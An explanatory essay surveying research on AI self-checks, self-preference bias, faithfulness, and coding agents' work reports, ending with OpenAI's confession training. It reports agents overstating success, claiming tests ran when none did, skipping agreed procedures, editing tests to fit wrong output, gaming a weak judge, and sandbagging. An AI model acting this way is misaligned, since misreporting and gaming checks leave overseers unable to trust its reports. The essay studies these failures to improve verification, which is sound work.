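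How much self-correction helps also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains on logic puzzles in which the model sets variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without any right answers becoming wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

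This is encouraging for self-checks on explicit constraints, but a constraint that code can check easily may still be hard for a model. Checking the puzzles takes only a series of small lookups, while checking a word limit requires an accurate count. In Vasileva's tests of written constraints, described in the previous section, a review helped GPT-5.5 only a little and Claude Opus 4.7 not at all.

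### Checking the easiest part

Suppose a model writes a product description offering a kettle for £38 with free delivery. The supplier does charge £38, but it delivers free only on orders over £50, so the delivery claim is false. When the model fills in a field called `facts_match_source`, it might notice that the price matches and write `true`.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied errors of this kind in claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. In the usual benchmarks, a false claim has one conspicuous fault, such as a changed number. They added false claims whose most conspicuous part was right but which misrepresented how several pieces of evidence were related. The table shows the percentage of false claims that four of the eight commercial models rejected.

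| Model | Trials: conspicuous | Trials: hidden | Tables: conspicuous | Tables: hidden | Charts: conspicuous | Charts: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 | 73.9 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 60.6 |

All eight models did worse on hidden faults in all three areas. Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest. But they treat a part as more prominent the more directly the evidence supports it, without the need to combine several pieces. Their hidden faults are therefore also harder to work out, and a model that tried to check everything could get the same results.

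Their next experiment supports this second reading. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one did not consistently improve their results, but explaining how the facts fitted together helped on all three kinds of evidence. The models seem to have had trouble combining facts they already had. If so, splitting `facts_match_source` into `price_matches` and `delivery_matches` would stop the model from skipping the delivery claim, but the model would still have to compare £38 with the £50 threshold.

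Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. Gemini 3.0 Flash caught more hidden faults when instructed to list every part of a claim and accept it only if the evidence supported them all, but it also rejected more true claims. In a self-check field, that would mean fewer false passes but more good descriptions marked as bad.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check its own answers to 200 AIME problems and 200 graduate-level science questions. When it correctly rejected an answer, its reasoning identified the actual error only 25.6% of the time on the AIME problems and 25.3% on the science questions. A strict instruction raised these figures to 29.0% and 27.3%. A correct `false` can therefore come with a wrong explanation, which matters to anyone who uses the explanation to repair the text. The result doesn't show that the model stopped at the most obvious step, because GPT-4o-mini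 is old and small and these problems are very hard for it.

### Going easy on its own text

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a format very close to a self-check field. Twelve models judged their own and one another's outputs, one rule at a time, and returned a JSON object with a single true/false field, `criteria_met`. Code could check every rule. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues divided the false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average false-pass rate on the outputs of unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge wrongly passed its own outputs at a higher rate.

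On simple writing rules such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53. When the judges had to predict whether code would pass a test, the ratios were much larger for some models, with 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean it strongly favours its own code. It judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so it probably gave other models' code very few false passes, and dividing by a tiny rate produces a huge ratio. GPT-5 could also easily misread a problem when writing the code and misread it again as the judge. When Pombal and colleagues compared tests of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. But they based difficulty on how well all twelve judges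 did, which can't identify the problems that GPT-5 in particular misreads.

A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only who seems to have written it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply)
               / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)
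```

Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct many of the errors they had left in their own replies. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training on text in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

Tsui planted those errors, so 64.5% doesn't estimate how often a model overlooks its own mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models therefore missed most of these natural errors whether the text was their own or the user's, as one would expect if a model makes the same mistake again when it checks the text.

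In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured ratings instead of corrections. Models wrote patches for real software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn, or in a fresh conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. Tests showed which patches worked. The table gives the chance that a random working patch got a higher rating than a random faulty one. Guessing would give 0.5.

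| Where the model gave its rating | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The models mainly overrated their own faulty patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the figure stayed at 0.99 regardless of layout. A self-check field is in the same response as the content it checks, which was the worst of the three positions. In a related test on insecure code, allowing more private reasoning did not consistently help, so Tsui's good results for reasoning models may not carry over to ratings.

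Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who had written a patch barely affected its judgment. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such labels did change scores. Ten models chose sets of story elements from a fixed list, which removed any writing style, and then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Labelling a set "your own selection" raised its score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", while who had actually chosen the set changed the score by only 0.02.

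The two results differ less than they seem to. The differences that Khullar and colleagues call small were typically within 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, or 5% of the range, and 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range. Chae and colleagues also found the effect in scores for research proposals, but there the "own" label lowered the feasibility score.

When the selections were unlabelled, models' apparent preference for their own disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for quality and left out two judges whose ratings barely varied (at least 81% fell on two neighbouring scores). *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared outputs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the other model's. A general preference for its own writing is therefore a weak explanation for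 a model's false passes. There is better evidence that a model rates its output less accurately right after writing it, which a developer can avoid by asking for the rating in a fresh conversation.

### When the form steers the diagnosis

A schema can also influence what the model finds. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions that required facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed the error and tried again, with a limit of five attempts. In one condition, it wrote the diagnosis as free text. In the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error categories and then write a correction rule.

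Accuracy fell from 50% with free text to 38% with the forced categories. Of the 100 questions, 23 went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.9% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In 96 of the 100 runs, the model first diagnosed a formatting problem, and in 58 it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt.

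Zhou argues that satisfying the schema leaves a small model with too little capacity to find deeper errors. Runs that went from right to wrong used an average of 4,006 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,850 for questions the model got right in both conditions. This fits the explanation, but a token count doesn't show what the model used the tokens for.

A simpler explanation is the scoring rule. The program that gave the model feedback seems to have required an exact match with the answer key. In one example, the model answered "Three" when the key had "three centuries", and the program marked it wrong. Blaming the format was correct in that case, and may have been correct in many of the 96. Zhou acknowledges that exact matching probably inflated the number of formatting errors. Without an independent label for the cause of each failure, nobody can tell how many diagnoses were mistaken.

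The choice of questions also favoured free text. Zhou picked 55 of the 100 because the free-text method had solved them after an initial failure. Any other method would probably get some of those wrong, and a second run of the free-text method might too.

The study is therefore only weak evidence that filling in a form uses up effort a model needs for checking. It is still a good reason to test lists of error types before relying on them. If the shop adds a `failure_reason` field, it could put a free-text explanation before that field and include "other" as an option, then test the field on failures whose cause is known.

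### Following a rule without being able to state it

A model may also obey a rule that it can't report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another learned from a reward for leaving them out. Neither method included a statement of the rule. Agarwal then tested the models on 100 new dishes.

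| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients it lists as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one of the five when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Training made the models follow the rule far more often but list it less often. The last row shows that the trained models also became less likely to mention these ingredients at all, even when describing someone else's recipe. This may explain why they listed the rule less, since a model that has learned not to write "butter" will have trouble reporting that it avoids butter.

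The untrained model had no such rule, so its score of 0.48 can't measure self-knowledge. The model was naming things that chefs commonly use. The fall to 0.16 and 0.07 is therefore better evidence that training suppressed certain words than that the models lost awareness of their rules. The score stayed at 0.16 when the imitation training included 20 additional examples that stated the rule.

In another test, Agarwal asked a model which ingredients it would personally use and compared its answers with the recipes it wrote. The model was 87.8% accurate at predicting whether each of the five ingredients would be absent. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%, so the model's predictions were somewhat informative about its behaviour.

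But asking the model which ingredients it would use is almost the same task as asking it to write the recipe, so it could do well by producing the same kind of list twice, without representing any rule. For some ingredients, it is also easy to predict from the dish alone whether the recipe will include them. For example, Scandinavian salmon dishes rarely contain soy sauce.

The wording of the question in a self-check field may matter. A model trained on the shop's house style might be able to predict what it would write but fail to list the style rules its text follows. The constraints in the kettle prompt are easier to report because the model can copy them. All of Agarwal's results come from one small model and five ingredients.

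Such reports may be unreliable, because a model can state a rule that has had no influence on its behaviour. Agarwal told the untrained model that its training had taught it to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. Although it had received no such training, it named at least one of the five ingredients in 65% of its answers.

### Did the check affect the answer?

Researchers mainly use two tests of faithfulness. In the first, they change the stated reasoning, let the model continue from the altered text and see whether the answer changes. In the second, they plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note that gives an answer, and see whether the stated reasoning mentions using it.

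In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often but gave other reasons for their choices. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to reasoning models' prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

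Tsui's planted errors also work as a test of the first kind. When Tsui planted a wrong step in Llama 3.1 8B's own solution to a GSM8K problem, the model almost never recovered, with a blind spot of 97%, so its answer clearly depended on the text it appeared to have written. A reasoning model built on the same base reached the right answer in 59.9% of cases, so its answers depended much less on the planted step.

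If a researcher plants a mistake in the model's stated reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is what a developer would want. The researcher has to read what the model wrote after the mistake to find out which.

The shop could apply the same method to the original kettle object, in which the checks come before `content`. It would stop the model just before it writes the description, edit the length check and let the model continue. A version with no length check at all is also necessary, because the field's name repeats the word limit and may help whatever the value is. With 1,000 descriptions for each version, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

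| Text before `content` | Descriptions of the right length |
|---|---|
| No length check | 700 |
| `"length_40_to_60": true` | 800 |
| `"length_40_to_60": false` | 790 |

Here, adding the field improved the descriptions by about ten points, but the gap between descriptions marked `true` and those marked `false` was only one point, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The field would be worth keeping as a reminder, but `true` would not be good evidence that a description had the right length.

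This test is harder to run on commercial models because, as Tsui notes, most don't let a developer write the beginning of the reply. The developer can paste the partial object into the user's message instead, but work by Tsui and by Khullar and colleagues suggests that this can change how the model treats the text. Editing the check may also have no effect if a reasoning model has already drafted the description privately, because that draft is still there.

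If the checks come after `content`, changing them can't affect the description, which is already written. The shop can instead lengthen the description from 33 words to 45, keep everything else the same and have the model fill in the check again. If the model writes `true` equally often for both versions, the value doesn't depend on the length. If it writes `true` for 45 words and `false` for 33, it has at least responded to something that changed with the length, though it may have formed a rough impression instead of counting.

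Two of Zhou's transcripts show that a model's next answer can have little connection to its written diagnosis. In the "Three" example, the model correctly wrote in its free-text diagnosis that the answer was right and only the wording needed work, but then gave the same answer again. With the forced format, it wrote a rule containing the exact words "Three centuries", copied them into its next answer and passed.

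In the other transcript, the model had to say which of two bands had more members. On its second attempt it correctly answered "Lawson", but the program failed to extract the answer and marked it wrong. In its next diagnosis, the model suggested that the other band was probably larger. It then rechecked the evidence, rejected that diagnosis and repeated "Lawson", which the program now accepted. Zhou presents this as a case where a deeper diagnosis led to the right answer, but the diagnosis favoured the wrong band, and the model had already answered correctly before making it.

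The labels used by Chae and colleagues come close to a hint test on structured output. Their judges returned JSON with a score for each quality and a justification of two or three sentences, and the label changed the scores. A full test would also search the justifications for any mention of the label. If a judge gave a set a higher score because of the words "your own selection" but praised only its originality, the justification would be unfaithful even if the set was original.

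The shop could run the same test by adding a line to some of its prompts saying that an editor has already approved the length. If `length_40_to_60` then comes back as `true` more often for descriptions that are too short, the line has influenced the check. A true/false field can't record that influence, so the shop would also need an explanation field to see whether the output attributes the answer to the editor's approval or to a word count.

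## Reports of work done: files read, tests run, fixes made

The shop can test `length_40_to_60` because the description is in the same object as the check. Fields that report actions are different. Suppose the shop asks an agent to open 50 supplier files one at a time, update the prices and test the website. The agent returns:

```json
{
  "files_read": 50,
  "read_individually": true,
  "tests_passed": true
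}
```

An agent could write this object whether it opened all 50 files or only three. No schema or word count can distinguish the two cases, because the files, the tests and the agent's actions are all outside the response. The evidence is in a log, where the software that runs the agent's tool calls can record each call, its arguments and its result. The model chooses the calls but doesn't write the log. In the notation of Bhardwaj and colleagues, *f* should take the log as its input instead of the field `files_read`.

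*AgentLTL* (2026) presents a system that checks agents' tool calls against rules. For questions about code, it rejects an answer if the agent listed a directory but never opened a file, even if the path in the answer appeared in the listing. It also rejects an answer that names something that didn't appear in anything the agent read. Counting calls alone would be misleading. In one run, an agent opened the same file five times, reading one section each time, while the definition it was looking for was in another file.

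### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models agreed to do with what their logs recorded:

```
compliance gap = stated compliance − actual compliance
```

Stated compliance is the share of sessions in which the model's text includes a claim to follow the user's procedure. Actual compliance is the share in which the model followed it, according to the log.

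In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either open them individually or use a batch tool. The table shows the average percentage of files they opened individually under four wordings of the request, with ten sessions for each combination of model and wording.

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | Urgent deadline | Appeal to a senior auditor's authority |
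|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

With the default wording, no model opened any file individually in any of the 60 sessions, although the models agreed to the procedure at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions, so the gap between its rates of agreeing to the procedure and following it was 100 percentage points.

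The 0% depends heavily on the wording of the request. When the request explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. In another experiment, a single correction from the user fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions with the default wording. A batched call makes `read_individually` false, but the model may still have read the files, so `files_read` could be right.

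Compliance varied widely between procedures:

| Procedure | Average compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Open each file individually | 0 |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4 |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20 |
| Read a file and report the findings before going on | 63 |
| Record a reason for each decision (an audit trail) | 97 |

Shin thinks models follow the procedures that their training rewarded, because raters like detailed reasons but can't see the order of tool calls. No experiment varied the reward, so this remains a conjecture. Models may also give a reason for each decision because the reasons are part of the visible output, where a user would notice if one were missing. The shop could therefore ask for one fact from each supplier file and have its program compare that fact with the file.

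When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%. Withholding the tool is a sensible safeguard if the procedure matters. But it removes the shortcut, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow the procedure as promised when the shortcut is available.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and Shin is the paper's only author. The results are good evidence that a model can agree to a procedure and then skip it, but they don't show how often current models do so. Also, "Yes, I will read each file individually" is a promise, while `read_individually` is for reporting finished work, and a model may be more accurate about one than the other.

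### What the two theorems assume

Shin also offers two theorems, one stating that training makes a gap inevitable and the other that nobody can detect it from text alone.

The inevitability theorem assumes that the training reward depends only on the model's text, that the user's benefit depends only on what the model does, and that the same text can accompany different actions. Two versions of a model could therefore earn the same reward even if only one follows the procedure, so the reward favours neither. To reach a positive gap, the proof also assumes that training rewards promises and that models take the easiest route. These assumptions are plausible, but the result depends on them, so "inevitable" is too strong. As Shin acknowledges, the theorem doesn't cover training that also scores the log.

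For the undetectability theorem, let *Y* be the text and *B* the behaviour recorded in the log:

```
D = B − E[B | Y]
I( D ; f(Y) ) = 0     for any judge f that reads only Y
```

E[*B* | *Y*] is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text, and *D* is whatever that prediction misses. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem is thus that, once everything predictable from the text is removed, the text gives no information about the rest.

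The proof also assumes that *D* is independent of *Y*, a very strong assumption for a yes/no question. Suppose that agents followed the procedure in 90% of the sessions that ended with a detailed report and in 10% of those that ended with a brief one. *D* is then either 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed report, and either 0.9 or −0.1 after a brief one. *D* depends on the text, so the assumption fails. It can hold only if the text settles the question completely or compliance is equally likely after every possible text, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion.

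Shin's own data suggest that the text contains a little information. Six models that judged sessions from the text alone were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. Nine people did worse. Their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, whereas guessing would have found about five. This suggests that the raters favoured the other two labels, rather than that the text gave them no information.

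This limit applies only to judges that have access to *Y* alone. A program that reads the log has direct access to *B*, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Shin reports that automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate against human labels.

### Ten announced fixes

A claim about a code change is easier to check because the code still exists after the agent finishes. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined announcements on a live platform with 19 agents, where one account reported fixes to the shared software. Ten of the reported fixes were changes to a named file. They searched each file for the protective code that the announcement described and did not find it for four of the ten fixes.

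None of the four cases behind the 40% failure rate is a confirmed missing fix. In two, the code was in a different file. In another, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search didn't cover. In the last, the code was in the named file after all, and Lei and Lei call their original verdict "not reproducible".

Another check in the audit failed three claims because the file was last modified before the announcement. But an honest report normally comes after the fix, so an earlier modification time doesn't suggest that the claim is false. A human author also operated the account that made the announcements, so the audit is weak evidence about language models. A wrong file name can still send the next developer to the wrong place, so it is safer to take the location from the version-control record than from the announcement.

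### What coding agents get wrong in their reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it, so their term is about whether a claim is accurate and supported, not what produced the answer.

They started from problems identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims from 297 cases. The records were good enough to classify 339 of these claims, some under more than one heading:

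| Problem | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported actions, quantities or check results | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Work or evidence credited to the wrong source, file or version | 28 | 8.3% |

These shares cover only errors that users noticed and objected to, so they leave out problems that developers quietly worked around. A feature that doesn't work is hard to miss, but few users would recount the files in a directory, so the table probably understates how common wrong counts are.

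To estimate how common false or unsupported claims are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%). A report usually makes several claims, and the paper's detection results imply that about one in five claims was false or unsupported. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so results may differ for company projects.

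A few lines of code would catch some of the errors. In one case, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14, although the directory listing showed ten. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. Other reports in that study gave counts, such as "modified 39 files", that nothing in the log could confirm. The value 50 in `files_read` could be the same kind of count.

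A checker that has the logs also needs to know what to look for. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of those the human annotators had marked. A version with instructions based on the problems in the table found 86.98%, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. However, the same researchers wrote the instructions and the annotations, so the two may share some errors.

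### A true report of a weak test

In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start. The test used a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program, and passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

A log would confirm that this test ran and passed. What went wrong was the conclusion the agent drew from it, which is a different fault from reporting a test that never ran:

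| Report | What the log shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | No test ran | Unsupported report of an action |
| The plugin should start normally | A test with a mock client passed | Real test, overstated conclusion |
| The plugin passed a test with a mock client; startup with the real program is untested | The same test passed | Honest report of a weak test |

The value `"tests_passed": true` would be correct for both plugin reports, so it can't separate an honest account from an overstated one.

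Weak tests are common even when agents check their work conscientiously. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks. They rebuilt each agent's files as they stood when the agent first had a complete solution, scored them with the benchmark's own tests, and compared the score with the result of the agent's first round of checks. The table gives the averages and the results for three of the models, in percent.

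| Model | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions that the checks exposed | Solutions passing the checks that were correct | Exposed errors that the agent repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| Average of ten models | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.4 |

The agents ran checks on 99.5% of their complete solutions, so a claim to have tested the work would almost always be true. Yet only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. Much of the difference between models in this share comes from how often their solutions were correct overall. Qwen's checks exposed a larger share of errors than GPT-5.5's, but so few of Qwen's solutions were correct that one that passed was still much less likely to be correct than one that passed GPT-5.5's checks.

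A failed check was far more informative, since 92.7% of the solutions that failed were wrong. Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it at first. An agent's statement that its checks passed could therefore be less reliable than these figures suggest.

The results describe the first round of checks, not a `tests_passed` field that the agent fills in at the end. By the end, the agents had repaired many errors, and average accuracy had risen from 31.9% to 57.3%. Luo and colleagues also used other models to find the first complete solution and classify the checks. Those models matched human-reviewed labels in 77% to 87% of a small sample.

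### Tests that share the error

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why such tests miss errors. Their agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate, for example, how it bends under a load. They studied 249 submissions from six models that failed an independent evaluation. Several weaknesses could apply to the same submission:

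| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| They left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| They tested only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| They used a reference with the same error or unvalidated assumption | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after testing and didn't test it again | 6.0% |
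| They allowed errors too large to be acceptable | 4.4% |

In one of the 71 cases with a shared error or assumption, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter. It used the wrong meaning in both its program and the expected results for its tests, so the tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. A log would correctly show that the tests ran and passed, so finding the error would require an expected result from another source, such as a published solution.

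A log would also show whether the code was edited after the last test, and often whether a test was edited just after it failed. In one example, Kimi K3 replaced a test's correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. If the agent reports only the final pass, the result is real, but the report omits the most important fact, which is that the agent changed the test.

These percentages apply only to submissions that failed. Correct programs may have had equally weak tests, so the study doesn't show that 28.5% of all agents' tests share an error with the code. The classification is also uncertain, because three judge models chose identical sets of labels in 104 of 249 cases and another model decided the other 145.

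Hamdi and colleagues also tried a separate tester, which wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, 79 of 85 attempts were correct. Astra alone got 70 of 85 correct, but it had only one response and couldn't run its code. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a separate tester.

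### Better fields for reporting work

One of the systems that Hamdi and colleagues tested accepted a program only if the agent's most recent run had ended without an error. It didn't check that the agent was submitting the version it had run, and 14 of the 15 cases of untested edits occurred there. A field for test results should therefore identify the version:

```json
{
  "command": "run_website_tests",
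  "version_tested": "a41f9c2",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "not_tested": "Checkout with a real payment"
}
```

The exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and 0 normally means success. The shop's software can fill in the first three fields from the log, so the model can't misreport them. The software can also count the supplier files and compare `version_tested` with the version that goes live. The model writes only `not_tested`, which may be incomplete but gives a reviewer somewhere to start. Yang and colleagues recommend similar details for work reports, but they haven't tested whether including them changes what people accept.

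Another model with access to the log can review claims that need judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instructs the reviewing model never to credit a requirement solely because the agent claimed to have met it. The reviewing model must cite evidence, such as a log entry, the final state of the files or the result of code it ran itself.

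## Training models to report their own failures

Companies can try to train models to give more complete self-reports, such as `not_tested`. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published their confessions method for this purpose in December 2025. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that reports where the answer fell short.

### How confession training works

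The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each (the reward) and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. OpenAI applied it to a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a user's request, and the usual scoring covers correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and aim the answer should have met, including implied ones. It assesses the answer against each and notes anything ambiguous.
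4. A separate judge model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessments are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. That score affects only how the model writes reports, and has no influence on the reward for the answer.

The training included a confession about a quarter of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. An honest report on the kettle description might look like this:

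```json
{
  "objectives": [
    {"objective": "40 to 60 words", "met": false,
     "evidence": "The description has 33 words."},
    {"objective": "Mention the price", "met": true,
     "evidence": "It gives the price as £38."},
    {"objective": "Avoid the word 'best'", "met": true,
     "evidence": "The word does not appear."}
  ],
  "uncertainties": [
    "The request did not mention delivery, so 'free delivery' may be wrong."
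  ]
}
```

Unlike the original self-check fields, this report comes after the content and lets the model give evidence and express doubt. But the model also writes the list of objectives, so it can leave one out. A schema with a fixed field for each constraint prevents that.

Separate rewards matter because the scoring of answers is imperfect. Suppose the judge of the answer can't count words and gives the 33-word description full marks. If a single score covered both outputs, the model could lose those marks by reporting that the description is too short. With separate scores, it keeps them either way and gets a higher confession score for reporting the fault. Confession rewards also shouldn't count towards the answer, because the model might then learn to break rules that are easy to confess.

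### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

The judge of the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more. In the confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time. But the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the code that tricked the tests, and the judge can easily verify that. In general:

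```
admitting pays if  P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)
```

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write false passes into its answers by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which made the judge less accurate. Yet the share of failures that the model admitted in its confessions rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were also accurate when the model had complied, so it was not confessing every time.

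This result is another reason to ask for checks separately from the content. A self-check field in the same object as the content is part of the answer, so ordinary training might favour `true` there just as it favoured "(12)".

The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to find. Suppose the model invented the claim that the kettle's handle stays cool. A judge with no information about the handle might accept 99% of reports that don't mention the invention. If it accepts only 95% of reports that fully admit it, because it sometimes misunderstands the explanation, training will favour leaving the admission out. The model could also fill its report with minor doubts and still look thorough.

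A trainer could give the judge more computing time, penalise omissions heavily, or include tasks with known faults. These measures would help most with faults that someone can confirm. But if the judge and the model share a mistaken belief, the training rewards a report that repeats it. The word-count experiment doesn't test this case, because anyone can confirm a reported miscount.

### How often the model confessed

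OpenAI ran 12 evaluations designed to provoke failures such as cheating, breaking rules and inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It* (Mitra, 2026) lists results for eight of the evaluations. The last column below is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the model did not confess.

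| Evaluation | Responses that failed (%) | Failures confessed (%) | Unconfessed failures, as a share of all responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing badly on purpose (sandbagging) | 14.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cheating on an impossible task | 89.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Secretly breaking a rule | 13.7 | 62.8 | 5.1 |
| Giving in to a jailbreak | 19.7 | 94.9 | 1.0 |
| Obeying the wrong one of two conflicting instructions | 17.1 | 80.4 | 3.4 |
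| Inventing general facts | 50.2 | 80.9 | 9.6 |
| Inventing facts about people | 38.0 | 81.6 | 7.0 |
| Breaking ordinary instructions | 4.2 | 22.5 | 3.3 |

Mitra puts the average confession rate at about 74%, so the model did not report roughly 26% of its failures. The 26% figure, not 4.4%, is the one to compare with the false-pass rates in earlier sections.

The model reported its failures least often for ordinary instructions, the category closest to the kettle's constraints, where it reported fewer than a quarter of them. This rate is imprecise because few responses failed, but it is far below the near-100% rate in the word-count experiment. In that experiment, the model was trained on the same task that OpenAI measured, and the task was so hard that failure was predictable. In one example, the model's private reasoning already included a warning that the counts might not be exact. A model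 that follows ordinary instructions 96% of the time probably fails mostly when it overlooks something, and it can easily overlook the same thing in its report.

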